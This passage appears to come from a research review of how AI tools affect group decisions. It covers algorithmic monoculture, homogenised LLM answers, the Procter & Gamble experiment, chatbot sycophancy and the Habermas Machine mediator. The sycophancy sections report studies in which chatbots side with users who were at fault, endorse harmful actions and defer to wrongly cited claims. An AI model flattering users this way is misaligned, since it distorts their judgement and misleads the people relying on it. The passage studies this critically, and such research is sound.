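The model assumes that each applicant is worth the same to both employers, that each employer hires one person, and that applicants accept any offer. It also assumes that the employers know how accurate each method is and that human panels err independently. Real panels may share errors. If both clinics' panels distrust applicants without a management degree, for example, a second panel adds less than the model implies.

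The theorem also covers only some algorithms. If the vendor's ranking overlooked Ana 3% of the time, both clinics would do better by sharing it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, monoculture makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, the employer picking later can do better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were small. In a case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the total value of the hires was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In a case with three firms, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

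Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each organisation picks its own adviser, any stable outcome achieves at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of organisations and sources of advice. They find the result reassuring, but it still allows up to half the value to be lost in the worst case.

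The limit also requires, roughly, that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A model that systematically marks down people with career breaks could violate this condition, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that without any such condition the loss has no limit. An applicant with a career break would also face the same rejection at every organisation that used the model, instead of being assessed separately by each.

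### How similar different models' answers are

Buying from different vendors may not give an organisation more independent advice. In "Artificial Hivemind" (2025), Jiang and colleagues put about 26,000 open-ended queries to LLMs and found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave similar answers, according to Parikh's summary in *The One-Word Census* (2026).

Jiang and colleagues compared the models' answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 when the embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The researchers used pairs of answers to different questions as a baseline for judging whether the models' answers were alike.

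*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that this baseline is too low. It reproduces the baseline, a typical similarity of about 0.11, and notes that any sensible set of answers to one question would exceed it, including answers from people. Ten directors writing about a clinic closure will all mention patients, buildings and money, however much they disagree. The models' excess similarity shrinks under a stricter baseline, built from answers to the same question that express different ideas. Parikh reports that 20% to 32% of such pairs already crossed the original study's threshold for similarity. Some excess remained, so the case for a hivemind is weaker than the name suggests but has not been refuted.

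Parikh's own test counts exact matches instead of using embeddings. He asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and to "pick a word". Most of the models received each of these 96 prompts eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. The most common answer made up at least 80% of responses for 28 of the 96 prompts, and 58% for the median prompt. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The 87 models from major laboratories agreed at least as much as the full set, so small or obscure models do not explain the agreement.

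People agree less than the models do. Parikh could compare the two in 20 categories, using surveys in which American students listed examples. The most common answer averaged 69% among the models and 36% among the students' first responses. Only 31% of students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students, but the models named it only three times in 828 answers. The comparison is loose because the students wrote long lists around 2004, while the models gave one word each. The models' answers varied more than the students' when naming countries, because two-thirds of the students named their own.

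These results do not measure correlated error, because naming an oak is not a mistake. Two models that agree on a correct repair cost do a board no harm. To find ρ, researchers would need questions with known answers, so that they could check whether the models make mistakes together. The census does make it unlikely that models from different companies are independent by default. If they name the same tree when hundreds would do, they may also suggest the same three options when a ministry asks how to reduce missed appointments.

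In a study of longer answers cited by Parikh, Wright and colleagues also found that each of 27 models offered less varied knowledge than a web search. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review studies in which LLMs tended towards the views of Western, educated and wealthy populations. They attribute this partly to training text that over-represents those groups, and partly to training that rewards models for predicting likely words, which favours common patterns over rare ones.

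### Better ideas for each writer, fewer different ideas in total

Similar answers matter only if people adopt them. To test whether they do, Dong and Yakura (2026) recruited 644 writers online for *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. Of these, 318 were native English speakers, and the other 326 had 34 different native languages between them. Each wrote a metaphor and a short explanation for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room.

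Dong and Yakura randomly assigned the writers to one of three ways of working. Some had no AI. Others saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing, and could adopt, change or ignore them. The rest wrote their own metaphor and then saw five AI explanations for it. Software measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same subject, so a higher figure means that the metaphors were more alike:

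| Writers | No AI | AI offered metaphors | AI offered explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other writers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Writers' metaphors became significantly more alike when the AI suggested them, but not when it only helped writers explain their own. Without AI, the non-native speakers produced a more varied set of metaphors than the native speakers. When the AI suggested metaphors, there was no detectable difference between the two groups, but the experiment was too imprecise to show that the AI had reduced the gap.

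When Dong and Yakura analysed each metaphor together with its explanation, texts by writers who had used AI only for the explanations were also more alike than texts by writers who had not used AI. Similarly, a board that asks members for their own views and then has an LLM polish the wording might keep the views but lose some of the differences in how members argue for them.

Individual writers had good reason to accept the AI's ideas. A separate group of 351 people scored the metaphors out of 100 without knowing how they had been written. AI ideas raised scores for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points, and scores for novelty and surprise by nearly 5 points among native speakers, with no clear gain for non-native speakers. Much as in the clinics' hiring, the tool could benefit each person while leaving the group with less to choose from.

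Dong and Yakura also tested whether simulated people could replace real ones. They gave three models personas based on the writers' ages, languages, education and politics, and asked each model to do the same task. Every simulated set was less varied than every human set, including the one in which people had used AI ideas. The best model reached 75.3% of the variety of the writers without AI. An organisation that asks a chatbot to "respond as" twelve different patients may therefore get fewer than twelve distinct views.

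The study is a preprint, and a metaphor about a messy room is very different from a policy recommendation. A board also has to reach a decision eventually, whereas the study's 644 metaphors did not need to agree. The study's result matters most while a group is still collecting options, because members cannot later choose one that nobody proposed.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The product-development experiment mentioned earlier took place at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. The working paper that first reported it, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), covered 776 participants. The published version, which has the same title, covers 791 professionals who work either in research and development (R&D), working out how to make a product, or on the commercial side, working out how to sell it.

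The researchers randomly assigned 154 people to work alone without AI and 155 to work alone with it, and formed 115 pairs without AI and 126 with it. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side. Participants worked online for a day on a real problem from their own part of the business (baby care, feminine care, grooming or oral care). They wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Those with AI had an hour of training and a tool built on GPT-4. The company promised to show the best proposals to senior managers, so people had a reason to try.

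Experts scored the quality of each proposal without knowing how it was produced. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (about 6%), individuals with AI 0.37 higher (about 10%) and pairs with AI 0.39 higher (about 10%). The difference between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant.

The experts also rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 (commercial) to 7 (technical). Among people working alone without AI, commercial staff tended to write commercial proposals and R&D staff technical ones. With AI, the ratings of the two groups' proposals overlapped almost completely. For instance, the AI might have suggested prices and buyers to an R&D specialist who would otherwise have written mainly about a new toothbrush bristle, and materials to a marketing specialist.

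Pairs' proposals also became more balanced with AI. Without it, they tended to cluster towards the technical or the commercial end, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the more influential member's view usually won. With AI, they formed a single cluster. The bimodality coefficient, which the researchers used to measure this, was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. Values above about 0.555 usually suggest two clusters, so the split without AI was mild.

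#### Integration or convergence

One explanation is that the AI gave each specialist knowledge from the other function. This would count as resolving a difference, because the proposal would answer concerns that would otherwise have come up later. The quality scores support this explanation, and so do the results for people who rarely develop products. Working alone with AI, they did about as well as teams with at least one regular product developer. Pairs with AI were also the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth. Roughly 15% did, compared with 6% of individuals without AI.

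Alternatively, participants may have converged because they all consulted the same model. If its typical proposal was midway between technical and commercial, anyone who copied much of it would have ended up there too. A substantial share of participants took more than 75% of their final text almost word for word from the AI, though some took none. Those who copied may still have shaped the AI's text through their questions or checked it carefully.

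*The Cybernetic Teammate* offers some evidence against homogenisation, but it concerns the quality of ideas rather than their content. The gap in quality between the best and worst of each participant's five ideas was about as wide with AI as without it. Ten teams could all propose a refillable bottle, and experts could still score the proposals from poor to excellent. The experts scored each proposal on its merits, so a good idea would not lose marks because other proposals repeated it.

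The technical rating doesn't show how similar the proposals are either, since two proposals that both score 4 can be nearly identical or have nothing else in common. A better test would be to compare the proposals written for the same business problem, count the distinct ideas among them, and ask the R&D member of each pair whether the final version dealt with her objections. If she still thought the bristle was impossible to manufacture, the balanced wording would have hidden the disagreement from her managers.

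The published results give good support to the claim that AI improved the typical proposal. It plausibly also integrated expertise, particularly for people new to the work, but convergence could produce the same balance, and both could have happened at once. Writers in Dong and Yakura's study received higher scores while becoming more alike.

The experiment also gives a reason to make some choices without AI. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. The AI users still chose better ideas overall, because they had better ones to choose from. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people may have scrutinised ideas less when the model approved of them, or understood borrowed ideas less well, but they did not test either explanation.

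The findings as a whole warrant caution because the pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for one day, and the model is now old. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and four of the company's employees co-wrote the paper. The experts did not know who had used AI, which protects the quality scores from much of the bias these ties might cause.

### Keeping judgements apart

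An organisation could consult several models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the averaging formula implies that three models would be equivalent to only about 1.15 independent advisers. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured the correlation for board decisions, but Parikh's census gives little reason to expect it to be low. When a model avoided the most common answer, it usually gave the same alternative as the others. For example, 91% of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup were mustard.

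Models from the same family shared more rare answers than Parikh's statistical comparison predicted, so using models from different companies is probably better than buying three versions from one. An unusual model is not necessarily useful, however. Phi-4, the least conventional in the census, gave many answers that no other model gave, but only 15 of the 22 sampled were valid. One invalid answer listed "barometer" as a type of weather. Dong and Yakura ran their three models separately and did not test whether mixing the results would restore variety. None of these studies tested whether a committee decides better with several models than with one.

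Varying prompts has been tested more, with limited success. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit" instead of a fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but durian made up 44% of all responses and the top three fruits made up 84%. Dong and Yakura's personas produced less variety than people do, though having the simulated non-native speakers write in their own languages before translating increased it. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, also increased variety up to a limit, but the one configuration that exceeded this limit produced gibberish for about one word in seven.

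Sourati and colleagues report a similar problem with opinions. Models told to speak for a particular group often miss the real range of views within it, and sometimes repeat outsiders' stereotypes of it. Giving each model different evidence is a more promising variation, but it is untested. One model could read only the surveyor's report on the clinic and another only the transport study. Their answers would then differ because they had different facts, not because one was told to sound sceptical.

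Some evidence suggests that recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, discussed above for individuals, also helps keep a group's ideas varied. In Dong and Yakura's study, metaphors stayed varied when writers wrote their own before the AI became involved. But those writers never saw an AI metaphor, so the study does not isolate the effect of writing first. Some might have switched if the AI had offered five alternatives after they finished.

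These studies did not test the practice in groups for judgements such as a repair cost. But the formula supports it, because nine people who have read the same AI summary no longer give independent estimates, even if they write them privately.

Another possible remedy is to give everyone a personal assistant. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) examines this mathematically, without human participants, and covers writing style rather than opinions. In its model, each writer repeatedly adjusts towards a mixture of their preferred style and the LLM's style. If everyone gives a shared LLM full weight, all differences eventually disappear. If they give it a weight of 0.9, each ends up with a style that is one-tenth their own. Assistants that adapt to their own users can preserve more variety.

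Variety in views is worth having only if it reflects what people know or value. If the finance director and the staff representative each had an assistant that learned their views, they would probably make fewer of the same errors than with a shared adviser, but the assistants could also entrench their disagreement.

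## Whether private use of a chatbot pushes colleagues apart or together

Suppose that at a meeting of the clinic committee, the staff representative accuses the finance director of burying the news about the bus route, and he calls her obstructive. That evening each describes the row to a chatbot. The chatbot tells him he was right to defend the budget, and tells her she was right to speak up for patients. Both come to the next meeting more certain, unaware that the chatbot also supported the other.

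The usual fear about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or has done, is that it will push colleagues apart by reinforcing their existing views. Evidence that people who consult similar models pick up similar ideas seems to point the other way. But a chatbot can affirm two people's opposing views while giving both of them the same facts, so whether they end up further apart depends on which influence is stronger.

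### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done or might do. They calculated the share of approvals among the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the action. If 30 replies out of 100 approve, 20 disapprove and 50 do neither, the rate is 60%. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

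Some of the prompts described behaviour that was harder to defend. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also approved of 47% of a set of deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Reddit votes can be wrong about who was at fault, but the researchers report that their findings held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead.

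Chatbots can also defer to users on matters of fact. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test by Fanous and colleagues of three models on mathematical and medical questions. The models were sycophantic in 58% of interactions, but that figure includes cases where the user was right and the model should have changed its answer. They were most likely to adopt a wrong answer when the user's objection included a citation. A board paper might claim that demand for rehabilitation will fall by a third, and cite a consultant's report that contains no such forecast. A chatbot may be less likely to dispute the claim if a director pastes it in with the citation than if the director merely asserts it. These models are now old, so the 58% may be out of date, but it is still sensible to ask about a doubtful premise without mentioning the plan that depends on it.

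### What affirmation does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm participants about as often as commercial systems do, and another to disapprove.

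People who discussed a real conflict with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who used the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger for imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had used the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the affirming one.

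In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told an AI had written it trusted the source less, but affirming replies changed their judgements just as much.

The experiments did not test people who consulted nobody. They also had no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The one-point difference is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose people who consult nobody rate themselves at 5 out of 7. The difference could arise because affirmation raises this to 6 while disapproval leaves it at 5, in which case the affirming chatbot has made the quarrel worse. It could also arise because disapproval lowers the rating to 4 while affirmation leaves it at 5, in which case the affirming chatbot has done no harm but has missed a chance to help. The first case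 would mean that the finance director and the staff representative should not have consulted their chatbots that evening, and the second only that they could have used better ones.

### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did include a group that never discussed the issue. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o in the first experiment. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their view, some with a version told to question it, and some with the standard model. The rest talked about cats and dogs.

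Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The standard model did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

These are small shifts from one short conversation, and the chatbot that produced the increase was instructed to agree. The study is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can entrench political views, but little evidence that an ordinary one does. The validating and questioning chatbots differed by about five points, which is nearly twice the effect of validation against the control group, so that figure alone would overstate what validation did.

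### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested people's choices rather than their stated beliefs. They recruited 1,510 American adults online in March 2026 and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, deciding how much money to send a stranger, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most tasks had real money attached. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study, which kept them from hand-picking ones that would give a striking result.

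For each task, participants read the description and said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, talk with an ordinary chatbot first, or talk with a more sycophantic one first. Every participant did some tasks in each of the three ways. Both chatbots used the same models (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2), but the more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it. Conversations lasted three minutes on average.

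Conlon and Schwardmann measured the polarisation of choices as the gap between the average choices of people who first leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that without AI, people leaning towards the stock fund put an average of $700 into it and people leaning towards savings put in $300, a gap of $400. After talking to the chatbot, the averages are $655 and $341, so the gap has fallen by $86 to $314.

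Other tasks have answers in hours or ratings, so the researchers divided each result by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the choices people made without AI. If the standard deviation in the savings task is $400, the $86 fall is 86/400, or about 0.22 standard deviations.

The dollar amounts are invented, but they match the study's average result. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people who leaned towards the higher option by 0.113 standard deviations, and raised the choices of people who leaned towards the lower one by 0.103:

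change in polarisation = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Without AI the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so three minutes with the chatbot closed about a fifth of it. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence was at least marginally significant in only ten. There was comparable evidence of divergence in only one task, in which people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

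The ordinary chatbot produced this convergence even though it was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share was 77% and the convergence nearly disappeared (−0.03, which could be chance). Sycophancy therefore pushes people apart, but something else outweighed it with the ordinary chatbot.

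The most likely candidate is the other 38% of the points the chatbot raised. Someone who leans towards an option has usually thought of the reasons for it, so a reason against it is more likely to be new. One participant was inclined to sign up for many paid counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could boost his earnings, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked some other explanations. Convergence was no greater in tasks where people took longer, which is evidence against the idea that they converged merely because the chat gave them more time to think. They also found that more flattery pushed people further apart, so the convergence doesn't seem to come from people being annoyed by flattery into reconsidering.

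Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and few predicted the result. Of these experts, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% said a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would work against this.

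### Why the studies can all be right

The findings can both be true, even though they seem to disagree about whether AI polarises people, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. An ordinary chatbot could easily leave people less willing to apologise than a disapproving one would, and still bring their investment decisions closer together than no advice would.

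The studies also measured different things. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices about as far apart as without AI, but made people more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured. The gap between the two sides on this measure of confidence grew by 0.12 standard deviations. After using such a chatbot, two directors might each propose the budget they would have proposed anyway, but be harder to persuade to change it.

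The tasks also gave people little personal stake in their answers. Someone can change a tax estimate without admitting to bad behaviour. Even the moral tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's set, such as sharing money with a stranger, involved people with no history between them. The evidence of convergence was also weaker for those tasks. On a slightly different version of the measure, the estimate was 0.07 for moral tasks, which could be chance, and 0.16 for the rest. The difference could also be chance, so the study doesn't establish that moral decisions are an exception, but it gives little assurance that they aren't. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that results might differ for subjects closer to people's identity.

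The clinic committee has all these kinds of disagreement. A chatbot could plausibly bring the members' cost estimates closer together, do little to change their views on how much an extra forty minutes of travel matters, and make the argument about the bus route worse.

An ordinary chatbot can also mislead people on a question of fact. Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), gave 557 people a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they try to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guess that the numbers must go up by two, and test only sets such as 8, 10, 12. Each success makes them more confident, even though these sets would also fit the actual rule, "any rising numbers". In Batista and Griffiths's version, an unmodified LLM suppressed discovery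 and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People who instead saw examples drawn without bias found the rule five times as often.

The difference from the savings task is probably whether the chatbot brought up anything that could count against the user's first idea. Other results fit that explanation. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme than the questioning one did when both supplied facts, but not when they only agreed or disagreed. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. A director would therefore do better to ask a chatbot for the facts that count most strongly against her position than to tell it to stop complimenting her.

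Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also talked to the chatbot for only three minutes. Chatbots can store details about their users, and in long conversations this can make them more likely to mirror a user's views, according to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found that personal information made them more emotionally affirming, but its effect on the independence of their judgements depended on the role they were playing. A finance director who has confided in the same assistant for a year may be getting different advice from the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. However, participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, so there is no sign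 that general experience of chatbots makes people easier to polarise.

### Better information or less independence

Two people whose views converge after consulting similar chatbots may have learned something, or they may both have adopted the chatbot's opinion. On the seven of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks that had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. This modest gain is evidence against the idea that the chatbot merely confused people into choosing something in the middle.

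The other 23 tasks had no correct answer. Participants became more certain, by another 0.12 standard deviations, that they had made the best choice for themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that the advice improved participants' decisions. That seems too generous, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty on these tasks even further, by 0.19, but on the tasks with correct answers it reduced errors by no more than the ordinary chatbot did, and possibly by less. Flattery may therefore raise certainty without improving accuracy, which would make certainty poor evidence of a good decision.

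Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports Cheng and colleagues' results alongside an argument by the Financial Times's data editor that AI tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. If he is right, people should welcome this influence when estimating a tax bill, but it is harder to say why they should when deciding how much of their own money to give away, since no expert knows the answer.

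Even when a question has a right answer, a chatbot can make each member more accurate without making the group more accurate, because errors that members pick up from the same chatbot don't cancel out.

A committee can also lose information when its members' views converge in private. Suppose the staff representative's chatbot has no information about the plan to withdraw the bus route. If it persuades her that transport problems after a closure are usually manageable, she may arrive at the meeting with a milder objection and never mention the bus. The members will then disagree less without having dealt with the issue that divided them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made their decisions alone and never had to explain them to each other, so the experiment cannot show how often this would happen.

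### Comparison with organised deliberation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose another way to judge an LLM's influence where there is no correct answer. They compare it with the influence of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. People who disagree about tax can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. If conversations with an LLM move opinion in the same direction as the poll, that is some reason to think the LLM's influence is benign.

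The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each to one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Three-quarters discussed their topic with one of six LLMs, and the rest, as a control group, talked to an LLM about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the LLM conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two changes were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about how AI chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). They found no such association in the control group, so using a chatbot does not seem to explain the result by itself.

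However, an average can hide differences in how people's views changed. Average support for a proposal rises by half a point if everyone moves up by half a point, but also if half the people move up by three points and the other half move down by two. After deliberation in the original polls, the standard deviation of people's answers had fallen by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas after the LLM conversations it rose by 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for those about chatbots. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but it did not narrow after the LLM conversations. The rise in spread was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so it may have had nothing to do with discussing policy.

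Even if the rise is real, it does not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, who measured the gap between two camps and not the spread across everyone. For example, four committee members might rate the closure out of 10. Two lean against it and both give it 4, and two lean in favour and both give it 6. After talking to chatbots, the opponents give it 2 and 7 and the supporters give it 3 and 8. The gap between the two camps' averages has fallen from 2 points to 1, but the four ratings are much more spread out. The committee no longer has two clear camps, but it also has no position that most members are near, so whether the chatbots have brought it together depends on what the chair needs.

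Deliberative polls have limits as a standard. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an LLM could move people in the same direction as deliberation but by different means, and that some other process might inform people better than deliberation does. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls. Half of the topics were also about how chatbots should behave, which is a slightly odd question to ask a chatbot for help with.

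For colleagues, the more serious limitation is that a private conversation with an LLM can change their opinions without helping them understand each other. Citizens in a deliberative poll hear from the people who disagree with them and can learn what those people are worried about. Someone who changes her mind by talking to an LLM may end up with the same opinion she would have reached through deliberation, but she knows no more than before about why the finance director disagrees with her.

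### Whether agreeable chatbots make colleagues harder to bear

A chatbot is available at any hour, doesn't interrupt and has no budget to defend. People who get used to that might find ordinary disagreement at work more tiresome, or mistake it for hostility.

Some of the evidence suggests that private use of a chatbot could push colleagues apart. In Rathje and colleagues' study, participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' study, some participants called the affirming chatbot "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Participants also rated its replies as better than the disapproving ones, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. If the staff representative judges her colleagues by the same standard, the finance director will look biased to her simply because he disagrees.

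But people do not seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one on usefulness and enjoyment. The differences were tiny (0.07 and 0.03 on five-point scales), but they give companies no reason to make chatbots more sycophantic. The researchers also sent the participants' opening messages to 54 other models and found no significant trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024. All the models' replies favoured the user's side to some extent, so people may like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, and still prefer it to being told they are wrong.

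None of this measures how people treat a colleague who disagrees with them. The drop in willingness to repair a conflict comes closest, but it followed a single conversation. Cheng and colleagues worry that repeated use could displace human relationships, but testing that would take a months-long experiment. Some employees could use an ordinary assistant while others use one that regularly argues the other side's case. Both groups would then respond to the same objection from the same colleague.

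Their data suggest that such an assistant could pay more attention to the other side, since the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The analysis was exploratory, and adding a sentence about the other side might not be enough to change the outcome. But the staff representative could ask her chatbot to put the finance director's case as strongly as he would, and then ask him whether it had described his view accurately.

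## AI mediators, facilitators and dissenters in group discussion

Colleagues who consult chatbots in private learn little about why the others disagree with them. An AI system that takes part in the group's discussion might help them understand these disagreements. It could be a mediator that writes statements meant to win the group's agreement, a facilitator that steers a live discussion, or a dissenter that argues against whatever the group seems to favour.

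### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The system deals with each member of a group privately, so the members never talk to each other. It uses two LLMs adapted from DeepMind's Chinchilla model, one to write statements and the other to predict how each person would rank them.

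Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They went through these steps:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion and the reasons for it, in about 65 words on average.
2. One LLM drafts many candidate statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. The other LLM uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
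4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as if the members had held an election, and the system shows them the leading statements.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The LLMs repeat the drafting and prediction with the critiques added. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of these and the earlier winner.

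The voting rule matters because an LLM that drafts dozens of statements will produce near-duplicates, which can split the vote. Suppose three members of the clinic committee would accept closure with a replacement bus, and two want to keep the clinic open. The LLM drafts three almost identical statements about the bus and one about staying open. If only first choices count and the three members each prefer a different bus statement, each of those statements gets one vote and staying open wins with two. The Schulze method, the sort of rule the Habermas Machine uses, compares the statements in pairs. Each bus statement beats staying open by three votes to two, so one of them wins.

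Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up from the same team, that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed. The specially trained Chinchilla system also did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger general model, though newer models may have closed that gap. But a committee secretary who pastes five opinions into a chatbot and asks for common ground gets neither the predictions nor the election, so the Habermas Machine results are weak evidence about that much more common practice.

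### What happened to the groups' disagreements

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, so for a board this is a comparison with a well-motivated colleague.

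The AI's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated them clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The critiques also helped. Across three samples, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had just spent effort on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which a version of the system that had not received the critiques wrote some of the revised statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

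People in a group can like a statement and remain just as divided, so the researchers asked members for their positions before and after, and measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. A five-person group split three to two scores 20, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one group in five moving from three-two to four-one while the rest did not change. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

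Reading and rating each other's opinions, without any group statement, did not raise agreement in a comparison sample of 372 people. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won. The procedure may therefore matter more than who writes the statement. If so, the AI's main advantage is that it writes one in seconds, while a person takes minutes.

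It is harder to say whether the system resolved disagreements or hid them. Members gave their positions in a survey rather than in front of the group, so politeness probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But in 60.3% of rounds members said their view had not changed, and in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text. Some people evidently preferred the group's wording without having changed their minds, perhaps because it was better written than what they had produced in five minutes. The agreement score also counts only which side people are on, so it includes a move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" but not one from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree".

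### How minorities fared

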